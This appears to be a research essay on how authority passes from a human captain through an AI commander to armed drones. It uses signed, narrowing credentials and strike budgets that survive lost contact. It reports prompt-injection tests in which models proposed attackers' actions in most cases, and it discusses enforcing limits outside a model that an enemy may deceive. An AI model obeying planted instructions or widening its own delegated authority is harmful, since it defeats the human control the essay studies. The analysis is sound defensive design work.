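Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that the system should check each action when an agent attempts it, even if the agent holds a valid credential. The check should establish whose authority the agent is using, for what task, through which chain and within what constraints. They do not treat the orchestrator as inherently trustworthy. Sub-agents may also have hidden instructions, separate memories and independent credentials, which create "opportunities for authority to drift". The review deals with databases, email and other software tools. Applying it to weapons is an untested analogy, although authority passes down a chain in the same way.

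Ordinary language makes the drift hard to notice. Freestone, in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, argues that this is because words are ambiguous and speakers leave much of their meaning to context. In a programming language, each symbol has one meaning, and the programmer has to spell out everything the computer needs. Military orders fall somewhere between the two. Standard vocabulary, fixed formats and call signs remove some of the ambiguity, but officers still rely on shared training and culture.

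The table follows the captain's order through three restatements. The captain has added a condition about civilians.

| Stage | Wording | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Captain's spoken order | Attack air-defence radars and missile launchers in the marked area until 15:00, six releases at most. If civilians are near a target, check with me before firing. | |
| AI commander's mission plan | Destroy air-defence radars and missile launchers in the marked area before 15:00. Maximum six releases. Refer any target with civilians within 200 metres to the captain. | "Near" becomes a distance |
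| AI commander to the eastern group | Destroy missile launchers in the eastern sector before 15:00. Maximum two releases. Confirm that no civilians are within 200 metres of a target; otherwise refer it. | The group has to make a check |
| Eastern group to one drone | Destroy the missile launcher beside the farm before 15:00. One release. Area confirmed clear. | The condition becomes a report |

Each version is a reasonable reading of the one above it. The last is narrower than the captain's order in area, targets and number of releases, so a program comparing those three limits would accept it, even though the condition is missing. Suppose the group checked the farm at 14:10 and a family has since come back to feed the animals. The armed drone has no instruction to look again or to ask the captain. A signed limit passed down the chain unaltered could at least have kept the condition attached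 to the order.

Soldiers guard against such losses with readback, in which the recipient repeats the order to the sender. Readback helps less when each machine repeats its order only to the one above it, because all three checks in the table might pass even if part of the captain's order has been lost. To catch the loss, the captain would have to hear the drone's final instructions, but there are far too many of them.

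Even a low error rate would produce many faulty orders at this scale. At one revision every thirty seconds, the twelve drones receive 4,320 orders in three hours. Suppose the AI commander's plan keeps the captain's condition, and each later restatement independently drops it one time in a hundred. Each order is restated twice between the plan and the drone, so about 2 per cent, or 86 orders, would arrive without the condition. The error rate is invented, and real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a model that misreads a phrase once may well misread it every time.

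Freestone recommends against using language models for tasks that involve high trust or autonomous decisions, but considers them relatively safe for low-stakes work such as summarising and translating. That low-stakes work presumably does not include translating orders for armed drones. Better models could help by inferring more from context, but no model can reliably infer a fact that the captain never mentioned and that nothing in its data reveals. It could detect the gap and prompt the captain for the missing information, if the captain can be reached.

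### How far down to delegate

Jamming is the clearest military reason for letting machines below the orchestrator make decisions. A drone that needs instructions from the orchestrator before every manoeuvre is of little use once the link fails. Battlefields are full of electronic interference and bandwidth is scarce, so each drone needs substantial computing power on board and must operate "semi-independently" (DroneDJ, 2026).

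DARPA also expects future wars to unfold "at machine speed". If a mobile launcher stops, fires and drives off within a few minutes, it may be gone before a unit can ask the captain a question and get an answer.

Losses are another reason. Enloe, a US Air Force captain, makes the fullest argument on this point in *Designing for Doctrine*. He compares a centrally controlled swarm to the drone displays over the Olympics, where one system directs each aircraft to an exact position. He prefers self-reliant drones that can take a mission-type order, which sets the aim and leaves the method to the recipient. His model is a computer simulation of flocking birds, in which each bird avoids collisions, controls its speed and stays near the others. The flock can lose any member and survive because no bird needs to track all the others. Enloe concedes that the result may be less precise, but suggests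 that the mission may not require more precision.

That is easy to accept for flying. Enloe's examples are mostly about navigation, keeping formation and staying out of a neutral country's airspace, where a drone that strays a few metres usually does no harm. Small errors matter more when choosing a target. At Kunduz, the wrong building was only about 300 metres from the coordinates. His argument therefore supports delegating tasks far down the chain much better than it supports delegating engagement authority with them.

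The technology is also immature. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* notes that true swarming remains largely unproven in combat, and that public displays rely on programmed routes and central control, which would hold up badly under electronic attack. The operator may not know what the drones are doing, and without an accurate display could be looking at a plan they have already abandoned. DIU's guidance requires the software to show realistically which vehicles are in contact and what they are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control".

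As a compromise, a person can choose the targets before launch and leave the machines to work out how to reach them, as Auterion says happened in the Swarm Forge test. This suits a radar that stays in one place but doesn't help with launchers that nobody has found yet. For those, the captain must either authorize strikes on a whole class of targets in advance or accept that some launchers will get away.

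## Signed delegation chains: what a guarantee of narrowing covers

The captain cannot read thousands of orders, but software can compare each one with the order above it. The software would enforce attenuation, the rule that an order may grant only authority that the order above it granted. If every order follows this rule, the last drone cannot hold more authority than the captain gave, however long the chain is.

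Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) describe a working system of this kind in *AGENTCAP*. They built and tested it for software agents that use tools such as email and bank transfers, not for weapons, so applying it to the captain's mission is an analogy.

### What a credential contains

AgentCap's basic credential permits one action on one resource, such as a transfer from a bank account. It specifies the agent that may use it, the purpose the agent declared, the session in which it is valid, the expiry time and the number of calls it covers. In the banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A policy engine, ordinary software outside the AI model, decides whether to issue the credential and signs it.

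An agent that holds a credential can create a child credential for another agent. The child credential records who delegated it, who receives it, which parent credential it came from and how many further delegations may follow. The delegating agent itself signs the child credential. In the captain's mission, the captain would sign the root grant, the AI commander would sign the grants to the three groups, and each group would sign the grants to its drones.

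Suppose a drone presents its credential to release a weapon. Under AgentCap's procedure, a gateway in front of the weapon would start with that credential and work upwards. It would check the group's signature, confirm that nobody had revoked the credential, and compare its limits with a copy of the group's limits saved at the moment of delegation. It would then do the same for the group's own credential, and finally check the root grant against the captain's public key. A failure at any link invalidates the chain, and the gateway repeats the checks for every use, even if the chain passed a minute earlier. The gateway also checks the expiry time, the remaining uses, the drone's identity and whether the credential covers the attempted action.

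If the captain decides at 13:30 to halve the area, the saved copies further down the chain still show the old area. The captain would probably have to revoke the root grant and start a new chain.

AgentCap also limits who may delegate to whom. Every link needs a rule that names the type of agent giving authority and the type receiving it. One rule in the banking example lets supervisors delegate to workers, to a maximum depth of three. The captain's mission would need one rule that lets AI commanders delegate to groups and another that lets groups delegate to drones. Without a rule that lets drones delegate to other drones, a damaged drone could not pass its permission to fire to a neighbour, and the group would have to issue a new credential.

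Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, define delegation depth as the number of further links that a holder may add to a chain, so a depth of zero forbids any onward delegation. Depth limits the length of a chain but not the number of recipients, so a group with a depth of one could still give credentials to a hundred drones.

### Narrowing the captain's grant

In AgentCap, a child credential must have exactly the same action and resource as its parent. It can't expire later or allow more calls than its parent, and its depth must be smaller. These rules are enough for a bank transfer but not for the captain's mission, because the AI commander needs to give each group only part of the area and only some of the target types.

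Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, use a more flexible rule for office agents. Each list in the child's grant, such as the permitted operations or the permitted destinations for data, must be a subset of the parent's list. Together with AgentCap's rule on expiry, this suits a mission envelope. Let a grant G consist of an area A, an expiry time e, a set of target types K and a depth d. A child grant G′ attenuates G if four conditions hold:

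A′ ⊆ A, e′ ≤ e, K′ ⊆ K, d′ < d

The symbol ⊆ means that the first set lies inside the second or equals it. The marked area in the table is a rectangle, 12 km from west to east and 8 km from south to north, with distances measured from its south-western corner.

| Field | Captain to AI commander | AI commander to eastern group | Eastern group to drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area, km east | 0 to 12 | 8 to 12 | 9 to 10 |
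| Area, km north | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 | 3 to 4 |
| Expiry | 15:00 | 15:00 | 14:30 |
| Target types | Air-defence radar, missile launcher | Missile launcher | Missile launcher |
| Depth | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both child credentials pass the narrowing check. The group's credential expires at the same time as the AI commander's, which the rule allows. The delegation depth must decrease at each step, so the chain ends at the drone.

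Now suppose another launcher drives east, and the group tries to give a second drone the strip from 11 to 13 km. The expiry, target type and depth match the first drone's and are acceptable, but the strip runs a kilometre past the eastern edge of the group's area. The request fails the area check, A′ ⊆ A, and the second drone receives no credential.

DelegateGuard refuses such a request at the moment of delegation, before the receiving agent can act. In its designers' example, an agent summarising a contract tries to let a formatting agent send data to an outside web address. The monitor rejects the grant because the address is not among the summarising agent's own permitted destinations.

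A system can also trim a request that is too wide. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives each agent the overlap between its parent's scope and the scope of its own role. If P is what a scope permits and X is what it prohibits, the overlap of two scopes is:

(P₁, X₁) ⊓ (P₂, X₂) = (P₁ ∩ P₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Permissions intersect, so the agent keeps only what both scopes permit. Prohibitions accumulate, so it must avoid whatever either scope prohibits. For example, the AI commander may attack radars and launchers but may not fire on a hospital compound. The eastern group's standing role covers launchers and supply trucks but excludes bridges. The group ends up with permission to attack launchers only, and must spare both the hospital and the bridges. If prohibitions intersected as well, the hospital would lose its protection simply because the group's role did not mention it. (Muruaga's own prohibitions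 concern combinations of actions, which raise problems of their own, but the rule for joining them is the same.)

For the second drone, trimming would cut the strip back to between 11 and 12 km. The drone would then take off with a valid credential that didn't cover the launcher it was meant to attack. Refusal seems better for weapons, because the group learns at once that it has to ask for more authority or let the launcher go.

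### The proof

Let S₀ be the captain's scope, S₁ the next one, and so on down to Sₙ, the last unit's scope. The guarantee is that Sₙ ⊆ S₀, and the proof is a short induction.

1. If there is only the root grant, the claim is that S₀ ⊆ S₀, which is true.
2. Suppose the claim holds after k links, so that Sₖ ⊆ S₀. The system forms the next scope by intersecting Sₖ with something else, and an intersection cannot contain anything that Sₖ lacks. So Sₖ₊₁ ⊆ Sₖ ⊆ S₀.
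3. The claim therefore holds for a chain of any length.

The proof also holds if the system refuses requests for more authority than the parent has, instead of trimming them, because every child it accepts is still contained in its parent.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) reaches the same result by working backward from the last temporary grant to a root grant. A second induction extends the result from grants to actions, showing that the effects of every action the system admits lie within the combined root grants. If two officers have each given the AI commander a mission, a drone's action has to fit one of the two root grants, but neither officer can assume that it fits theirs.

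Muruaga's version also covers a limit on the total damage the chain may do. This requires the extra assumption that each agent inherits the running total its parent has already used up, because narrowing the scope alone does not limit the total.

### When the limits are words

Some fields are easy to compare. Expiry times and depths are numbers. If the areas are irregular polygons, a program can confirm that the drone's area is within the group's by checking that their edges don't cross and that one corner of the drone's polygon lies inside the group's. If the group's area has a hole, such as a no-fire zone around a hospital, the program must also check that the drone's polygon does not surround the hole.

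It is harder to tell whether one target type is narrower than another. A launcher bolted to an army lorry is clearly a military vehicle, but one on a towed trailer might count as equipment, and one inside a shipping container on a hired truck is hard to classify at all. So whether "mobile launcher" is narrower than "military vehicle" depends on what the people who wrote the two terms meant by them. Ibrahim and Li point out that attenuation requires an ordering of meanings, and that these orderings differ between fields. Their framework leaves the ordering to whoever writes the policy.

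DelegateGuard's prototype avoids the problem by writing purposes as paths, like computer folders. "Contract.summarize/format" falls within "contract.summarize" because it begins with the same words followed by a slash. If target types were written the same way, "vehicle/military/launcher" would fall within "vehicle/military", and a program could check this exactly. But a path puts each term in only one place. If one contractor files the launcher under "weapon/launcher/mobile", the check will refuse a sensible grant. If another files fuel lorries under "vehicle/military/launcher/support", it will accept a bad one. All participating drone makers would need the same list, and Surapani and colleagues found no widely adopted vocabulary even for the purposes and roles of office agents.

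A shared list of terms still does not settle which objects each term covers. Two drones from different makers might hold identical credentials to attack missile launchers, but if the image-recognition software on one of them applies that label to any long lorry with a raised load, that drone can attack more things than the other.

A language model could compare the terms without a list, but narrowing would no longer be guaranteed. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) separates envelopes with definite tests from probabilistic ones, in which a system infers from language, retrieved evidence or a model's judgement whether an action is allowed. The system should require a higher probability for more serious actions. This is a reasonable way to handle vague permissions, but the induction proof does not apply to it. If A definitely lies inside B and B inside C, then A must lie inside C, but if a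 model's comparisons are each 95 per cent likely to be correct and its errors are independent, the chance that both are correct is only about 90 per cent.

Some conditions may have no matching field in the receiving machine's format. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose that software translating between two systems must refuse a request if it cannot express a mandatory constraint. Under that rule, a drone whose format had no field for "refer targets with civilians nearby to the captain" could not receive the order to attack the launcher beside the farm. This would prevent the captain's condition from being dropped without notice, but some older drones might have to stay on the ground.

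### Enforcement outside the model

The AI commander should be free to propose how to divide the mission, but it should not decide whether its own proposal is narrow enough, because an enemy may have written some of the sensor reports and messages it reads. A false message that the captain has extended the area might convince a language model, but it would not change the signed root grant that a separate program compares new grants with. Muruaga therefore has infrastructure, not the agent, compute each agent's scope.

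Tests of DelegateGuard show why the separation matters. Two open models were run on 45 simulated office tasks that contained hostile instructions. One model proposed the attacker's action in 42 cases and the other in 44. The monitor, which did not rely on either model's judgment, blocked all of these actions.

Surapani and colleagues accept that training can make models propose fewer unauthorized actions, but they regard it as a supplement because a model complies only with some probability, nobody can verify its behaviour against every hostile input, and it leaves no evidence of a policy decision. A written instruction such as "never fire outside the area" has the same weaknesses, since it works only if the model follows it.

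Burak Oktenli makes a military case for the same arrangement in a commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that a safeguard inside an AI system shares the system's blind spots, so an enemy who can deceive the system may deceive the safeguard too. He would put the binding check at the point of action, ideally in hardware that the AI does not control. Before a high-stakes action, the machine would wait for a fixed period and abort if authorization had not arrived. This default makes sense for the captain's attack on launchers, where waiting usually risks only a missed target. It is harder to justify for a weapon that defends a base against incoming missiles, where doing nothing can also kill people.

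Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to place a check. Moving it away from the model and closer to the resource gives it more power to stop an action but less information about the task. A lock on a drone's release mechanism could reliably compare the credential with the drone's position and the clock, but it would have no information about the family that has come back to the farm.

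Designers also have to choose whether a gateway looks up the limit in a policy or the issuer writes it into the credential. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues for the credential, because a later policy mistake then cannot widen what an earlier authority signed. The paper presents a design without test results, but the argument is straightforward.

### Stolen keys and captured drones

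The proof starts from the captain's grant, so it offers no protection if that grant is false or too wide. Anyone who steals the captain's signing key can issue a root grant for any area, and every chain beneath it will verify. A staff officer who enters the wrong corner of the area can cause the same problem by mistake. AgentCap assumes that attackers cannot forge signatures or bypass the gateway, and it treats the policy engine and its keys as fully trusted. DelegateGuard also cannot correct a root grant that is too broad.

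An enemy who captures a unit's key gains only the authority delegated to that unit. With the eastern group's key, an enemy could send drones against anything that passes for a missile launcher in the eastern strip until 15:00, and could issue more child credentials for the same strip. The other units would refuse anything beyond those limits. Muruaga makes this a formal guarantee that the captured unit's scope and budget limit the damage.

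That guarantee holds only while attackers cannot bypass the enforcement point. This is a fair assumption for a server in a locked building, but someone who captures a drone can take its enforcement point apart. The guarantee would then do much more to protect other drones from false orders than to prevent misuse of the captured one.

An enemy could also capture or corrupt a machine higher up. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) observes that the credentials below it would normally stay valid. The paper separates the authority an agent has received, D, from the authority it may use at the moment, E(t), and requires that E(t) ⊆ D at all times. If a trusted monitor reports at 13:00 that someone has tampered with the AI commander, the groups keep their credentials, but the system can reduce what they may do with them. When a required report is missing or out of date, the system denies the request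 by default, so a jammer could disarm the drones by blocking the reports.

Short-lived credentials need no warning, but they have a similar drawback. With AgentCap's 30-second lifetime, a drone would lose its permission half a minute after it lost contact. If its permission instead lasted until the captain's deadline of 15:00, it could keep firing for hours after the enemy had taken over the AI commander. The right lifetime depends on how often the links fail and how likely a takeover is, and neither is easy to estimate before a battle.

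AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after every refusal. Under the default settings, an agent loses permission to make changes after two suspicious events, and the system isolates it after three. This makes it harder for an attacker to probe for gaps. But a drone group that was only following a launcher would also lose all its authority if it asked three times in quick succession for the strip beyond its eastern edge.

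### What a valid chain leaves out

A valid chain does not show that an attack is wise. Muruaga acknowledges that the system restricts which authority an agent can use and in what combinations, "not whether a single authorized action is the right one". If the launcher beside the farm has no missiles left, destroying it may achieve nothing except to reveal where the drones are, even though every field in the chain is in order.

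The chain also does not establish that the drone has identified its target correctly. If a camera labels a bus as a missile launcher, and the bus is inside the strip at 14:05, the credential permits the shot. The gateway compares the label with the permitted types but cannot verify that the label is correct. It cannot contain the blast either, so a weapon that lands just inside the boundary can do damage beyond it.

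The declared purpose has the same weakness. In AgentCap, the model supplies the purpose of each request, and the policy engine checks only that the purpose is on the permitted list. At Kunduz, a signed chain could have shown that the ground commander had no authority for pre-assault fire, but if he held a credential for self-defence, it would not have shown that his claim of self-defence was false.

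The rule also compares each child only with its own parent, so the groups' weapon releases can still add up to more than the captain's six. Preventing that requires a shared count.

### How strong the evidence is

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested delegation in controlled scenarios, and AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. A suite of 593 software tests also covers delegation and revocation, among other functions. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, because a three-level chain took a median of about 151 microseconds. At that rate, the 5,400 grants in the captain's mission would need less than a second of computing in total, though a drone's processor may be slower.

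The largest tests of AgentCap are less relevant to chains, because they mainly measure whether planted instructions can make an agent misuse its tools. On AgentDojo, a standard set of such attacks, AgentCap cut the attack success rate from 33 per cent to zero with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 46 to 5 per cent with the older GPT-4o. Each figure comes from a single run. Some of the remaining attacks worked because the hand-written policy did not cover a particular input. AgentCap also lowered the agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by between 3 and 12 percentage points across two sets of tests.

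The rules themselves can contain mistakes. A checking tool found that two rules in AgentCap's customer-service policy contradicted each other, which made the permission to delete a customer impossible to obtain. A similar mistake in a mission policy might leave a group of drones unable to fire, or unable to receive an order to stop.

Muruaga reports tests of 99 delegation chains that were two to eight links deep. Eight links is deeper than the captain's mission would go. As with AgentCap, the system's designer ran the tests.

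Surapani and colleagues, whose review ends in mid-2026 and does not include AgentCap, found that most of the proposals they read are designed to preserve the chain, narrow authority at each link, tie it to a task and leave evidence for an audit. They describe this agreement as "a shared design intuition among a small number of early sources", not a settled consensus. Newer designs add to the agreement, but several have had little testing. InterSAGE and the Agent Operating System are proposals, and Agent-ZTA relies on worked examples. The newer designs also share many ideas with older work on computer security, so their agreement is not fully independent.

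Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao list secure delegation between separately run organisations as future work. A coalition would need it whenever one country's AI commander gave a task to another country's drones.

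## Dividing a fixed number of strikes among units that lose contact

Narrowing alone does not keep the drones within the captain's limit of six weapon releases. If the AI commander gives each of the three groups a credential for six releases, all three pass the check, but together the groups can release eighteen weapons.

A permission to attack an area or a type of target can be copied safely. If two groups may both attack launchers in the same square kilometre, they can attack nothing together that one could not attack alone. A strike budget can't be copied safely because each strike uses up part of it, so two groups with copies could together exceed it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) draws the same distinction for software agents that spend money: two agents can hold the same narrow permission, but only one may spend the last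 dollar. The paper covers payments, messages and paid calls to outside services, so applying it to the captain's mission is an analogy.

A running total that each unit inherits from its parent, as in Muruaga's design, would not solve this by itself, because the three groups fire in parallel and none has the others' totals.

### Shares that add up

The obvious repair is to limit the sum of the shares. If the AI commander has b releases left and gives b₁, b₂ and b₃ to the three groups, then:

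b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≤ b

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) applies this rule to software agents. It opens with an accident from late 2025, in which two of the four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The system had no budget limit or stopping condition, and the team discovered the loop from a $47,000 bill. Under Ye and Tan's scheme, a contract caps each resource an agent uses, such as computing time or calls to paid services. An agent may subcontract, but its subcontractors' budgets have to fit inside its own.

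Shares of two, two and two satisfy the rule, but three shares of three do not, because they add up to nine. The rule also applies within each group, so the four drones in a group with two releases can authorize only two shots among them.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) proves by induction that a hierarchy of any depth stays within its total budget if each unit's own use, plus the budgets of the units directly below it, stays within that unit's budget. The paper's software checks the whole plan against this rule before any agent starts, whereas Agent Contracts, according to the paper, enforces the rule only while the agents run. An early check would catch a plan of three, three and three while the drones were still on the ground, although the AI commander would have to repeat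 the check whenever it revised the plan.

Their proof assumes that every action uses a fixed amount of the budget. This assumption suits weapons better than language models, because a drone can count a release before it happens. Zhu and Wang point out that in Agent Contracts, a single call may exceed the budget before anyone knows how much it used.

Software can also break the rule by accident if it stores a budget as an ordinary number, which any part of the program can copy. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 incidents in which AI agents overran their budgets and presents a software library that lets a program move a budget but not duplicate it. If the program loses track of a budget, at worst some of it goes unspent. This protection works inside one program, but the drone groups run separate programs on separate machines.

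Another option is for all units to share a single count of strikes. *FactGate* (Wu, 2026) uses a shared count to limit how much data an AI agent can extract from a database. The agent and all its helpers draw on one ledger, so the agent cannot get more data by adding helpers. Drones would have to contact the ledger before every strike, which jamming prevents.

### A group that falls silent

At 13:00 the AI commander gives two releases each to groups A, B and C. At 13:20 the enemy jams group A's radio link. After ten minutes without a reply, the AI commander presumes that group A has been lost and gives group A's two releases to group B.

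Group A is in fact intact. At 13:40 it finds two launchers and destroys both, using a credential valid until 15:00. Group B fires four weapons and group C fires two, so the drones have released eight weapons in total under a grant of six.

The AI commander's records satisfied the allocation rule the whole time, with shares of 2 + 2 + 2 before the change and 0 + 4 + 2 after it. Nobody forged an order, and no group fired more than its credential allowed.

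Zhu and Wang describe the same failure with a grant of two payments, one for each of two workers. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends a payment request, but the reply never arrives, so the controller declares A dead and reassigns A's payment to B, which makes that payment too. Then A's original payment goes through, bringing the total to three when the grant allowed two.

Waiting longer before reassigning the releases would not fix this. Group A would stay silent whether it crashed without firing or fired both weapons behind the jamming, so another hour of silence would not help the AI commander determine which happened.

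An earlier expiry time would solve only part of the problem. If group A's credential had expired at 13:30 and the drones' clocks were right, the group could not have fired at 13:40. But it could have fired both weapons at 13:25 and been unable to report it. Giving group B two more releases at 13:31 would then still have allowed eight releases in total.

### Keeping an uncertain release charged

Zhu and Wang's remedy is to treat the budget as a set of individual rights instead of a balance. In the captain's mission, the rights would be releases numbered 1 to 6, each in exactly one place at a time.

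1. The AI commander gives out exclusive shares. It removes releases 1 and 2 from its own ledger before sending them to group A, and nobody can use them on the way. The message has its own number, so if the AI commander sends it twice, group A does not receive four releases.
2. Group A makes a reservation before firing. When one of its drones is to attack a launcher, the group's ledger sets aside one release for that attack. The reservation is tied to the drone, the target and the largest number of weapons the attack may use.
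3. The ledger charges the release before the drone can fire. It marks the release as uncertain, or "quarantined", and in the same step saves a signed permit. Only then does the group send the permit to the drone's release mechanism, which checks it.
4. The charge stays until there is proof of what happened. A signed receipt for the shot makes it permanent. The group recovers the release only with signed proof that the mechanism never accepted the permit and never will.
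5. If no proof arrives, the release remains charged, or someone with the authority to do so writes it off. Once written off, it cannot come back, even if the drone later lands with its weapon still attached.

In the third step, the group's computer deducts the release from the ledger before it sends the permit. If it crashes between the two actions, the group may lose a release it never used. Sending the permit first would be riskier, because a crash could leave the ledger showing the release as available after the weapon had left the drone.

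Numbering each release also prevents double counting when groups merge. Suppose group B holds releases 3 and 4, group C holds 5 and 6, and B sends release 3 to C. An old report from B still lists two releases, while C's new report lists three. Adding the two counts gives five, although only four releases exist. Software that compares the release numbers would find release 3 in both reports and block the merger.

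The AI commander could recover group A's share by issuing a new generation of permits. Every release mechanism involved would first have to reject new requests under the old generation, a step called fencing. The AI commander would also have to settle every attack already under way, and it could move only provably unused releases to group B.

This is much harder with drones than with payments. If an agent crashes after contacting a payment service, the controller can usually still reach the service and check what happened. A drone carries its own release mechanism, so jamming the drone's link also cuts off the mechanism. Until group A is back in contact, the AI commander can neither fence the mechanism nor query whether it has fired.

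### The two conservation equations

Zhu and Wang's first equation accounts for every right that the original grant created:

Available + In transit + Reserved + Quarantined + Committed + Forfeited = Issued

"Committed" means a receipt has confirmed the shot, and "forfeited" means someone has written off the release. The table applies the equation to one attack by group B with two possible endings, and every row adds up to six.

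| Event | Available | In transit | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed | Forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain issues the grant | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI commander sends two releases to group B | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group B accepts them | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group B sets one aside for a launcher | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The permit becomes usable | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
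| Ending 1: a receipt confirms the shot | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ending 2: no proof arrives and the captain writes it off | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ledger could add up perfectly while the drones exceeded their limit. If a faulty mechanism dropped two bombs on one permit, the ledger would record one committed release and still total six. The second equation therefore connects the ledger to what the weapons actually did:

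∀ι ∈ Obs, ∃!o : Covered(ι, o), and Exposure ≤ B

Obs is the set of weapon releases that the mechanisms have recorded. Each release ι in Obs must have exactly one reservation o that covers it, and the paper adds that no reservation may cover two releases. Exposure is the number of weapons known to have been fired plus the most that could have been fired under uncertain or written-off reservations. It must not exceed B, the number issued.

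This limit works only if four conditions all hold, and Zhu and Wang give a counterexample for each. No two groups may own the same release, one permit may produce only one attack, the receipt must report every weapon used, and the mechanisms must stop accepting an old permit before anyone reissues the release behind it.

### Why cut-off groups cannot share a spare release

The captain might prefer to give each group one release and keep the other three in a common pool for whichever group needs them. This works while the groups can communicate, but Zhu and Wang prove that no software can make it work when they lose contact.

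Suppose groups B and C both know that one unassigned release remains, then lose contact with each other and with the AI commander. The captain wants either group to be able to use it without asking anyone, but also wants at most one weapon fired.

1. If only group B finds a target, B has to approve the shot, because the captain wants the release to be usable.
2. If only group C finds a target, C has to approve the shot for the same reason.
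3. If both find a target, B has exactly the information it had in the first case, so it approves. C has exactly the information it had in the second case, so it approves too. The groups fire two weapons with one release.

The argument holds even without a crash or faulty memory. Tossing a coin does not help, because if each group might approve the shot when it alone asks, both might approve when both ask.

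So the captain has to give up one of the two goals. Assigning the spare release to group B in advance keeps the limit, but group C can no longer use it. Leaving it with the AI commander also keeps the limit, but neither cut-off group can use it. A rule such as "the eastern group gets the last release" also assigns the release in advance, and it works only if both groups agree, before losing contact, on which of them is the eastern one.

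The self-organising drones that DARPA wants from its DICE programme face the same limit. If any of the twelve might lose contact with all the others, each can safely use only the releases already assigned to it. With six releases, at least six drones would have none.

### The cost of waiting

While group A's fate is unknown, groups B and C can make only four strikes between them. If A crashed before firing, the mission has lost a third of its strikes, and two launchers that B could have destroyed may drive away. Withholding A's two strikes from the other groups loses nothing if A has already used them. The AI commander cannot tell which happened, so it has to accept the possible loss.

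Zhu and Wang suggest giving larger shares to the units most likely to need them, keeping small reserves in several places and rebalancing before an expected loss of contact. For example, the AI commander could start each group with one release and hold back three. Losing contact with group A would then tie up one release instead of two, and five would remain usable. But B and C would need a release from the AI commander for every shot after their first. If the enemy destroyed the AI commander, the three releases it held back would be lost.

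The captain can also issue two more releases in a new grant. Up to eight weapons might then be fired, but a person would have accepted that number instead of software reaching it by mistake. However, each root grant has its own ledger, so two overlapping grants could together exceed a limit set by the captain's superiors without violating either equation.

A cruder way to enforce the limit is to load only six weapons, so that no software error could cause a seventh release. But with one weapon per drone, half the drones would fly unarmed, and a launcher might appear near an unarmed one. A strike budget is useful only when the drones carry more weapons than the captain allows them to use.

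An enemy who understood the scheme could jam one group after another, which would tie up the captain's releases without destroying a single drone. The scheme may still be better than one that reassigns releases after a timeout, because the same jamming could then lead the drones to fire too many weapons.

### Escrow and bounded counters in databases

Database engineers had already dealt with much of this problem. A business may keep copies of its stock record in several cities, and the copies may be out of contact when customers place orders. If the copies in two cities both show the same last item, both cities can sell it. When the copies synchronise, the record may correctly show zero items left, although the business has sold two items and had only one.

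Escrow methods divide the remaining quantity in advance. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a counter that stands at 40 and must not fall below 10. The difference is divided into 30 rights to subtract one, and each of the counter's three copies receives ten. A copy can use its own rights without contacting the others, and as long as none uses more than ten, the counter cannot fall below its limit. A copy that runs out has to obtain rights from another copy or refuse the request.

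The design, called a bounded counter, records how many rights each copy has created, given away and used. Suppose the first copy starts with all 30, gives ten to each of the other two and uses five. It has 30 − 20 − 5 = 5 left. Only that copy may record what it gives away or uses, so its record of those is always current. Its record may not yet include rights that another copy has sent it, but that only makes its estimate of what it has left too low. A drone group that has lost contact also needs a count of its remaining strikes that may be too low but is never too high.

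Earlier escrow schemes often relied on a central authority. Balegas and colleagues avoided this by letting the copies transfer rights directly. In their tests, the bounded counter had much lower delays than a database that coordinated every change. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018), an overview of data structures whose copies can change separately and merge later, describes the bounded counter as a way to enforce limits that normally need global coordination.

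Zhu and Wang build directly on this work and do not claim to have invented escrow. The database version is simpler because subtracting from the counter is the event that the limit controls. A weapon release happens outside the ledger, and the report of it may never arrive, so Zhu and Wang add the reservations, receipts and quarantine.

### Proofs and tests

The safety proofs cover an idealised version of the protocol. They show that the ledger always balances and that a late result cannot use a right that another unit has received. They also show that each cut-off part of the network can use only the rights it held when contact was lost, plus any in transfers it had sent that were still pending. These results apply to a real system only if its builders show that every operation in their software matches a permitted step in the model. Zhu and Wang have not shown this for their own prototype.

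The researchers also had software search every reachable state of a small model with two rights and two actors. It explored 16,592 states and found no violations. A second version of the model, written in another programming language, produced the same count. Both versions follow the same specification, so a mistake in it could have gone undetected in both. When the researchers deliberately allowed a right to be refunded after a timeout, the searches found a failure within five steps.

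The most practical test used two programs with separate databases. Across ten scenarios, Zhu and Wang forcibly stopped a program nine times, including just before and just after it saved a reservation. A separate checker found no violations in any scenario, and it detected the overspending when they restored the timeout refund.

But the prototype did not transfer rights between separate ledgers, which is what the AI commander does when it sends two releases to group A. Only the proofs and the small models support that part of the design. The tests also used no language models or real payment services, and the researchers have not published the test software. Both researchers are affiliated with Accentrust, a company that develops software for governing AI agents.

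The evidence for the simpler allocation rule provides little information about how it works when units lose contact. Zhu and Wang report that Ye and Tan found no violations in a test where three agents worked through 50 topics, but that the test did not include crashes or network failures.

### Assumptions that fail in war

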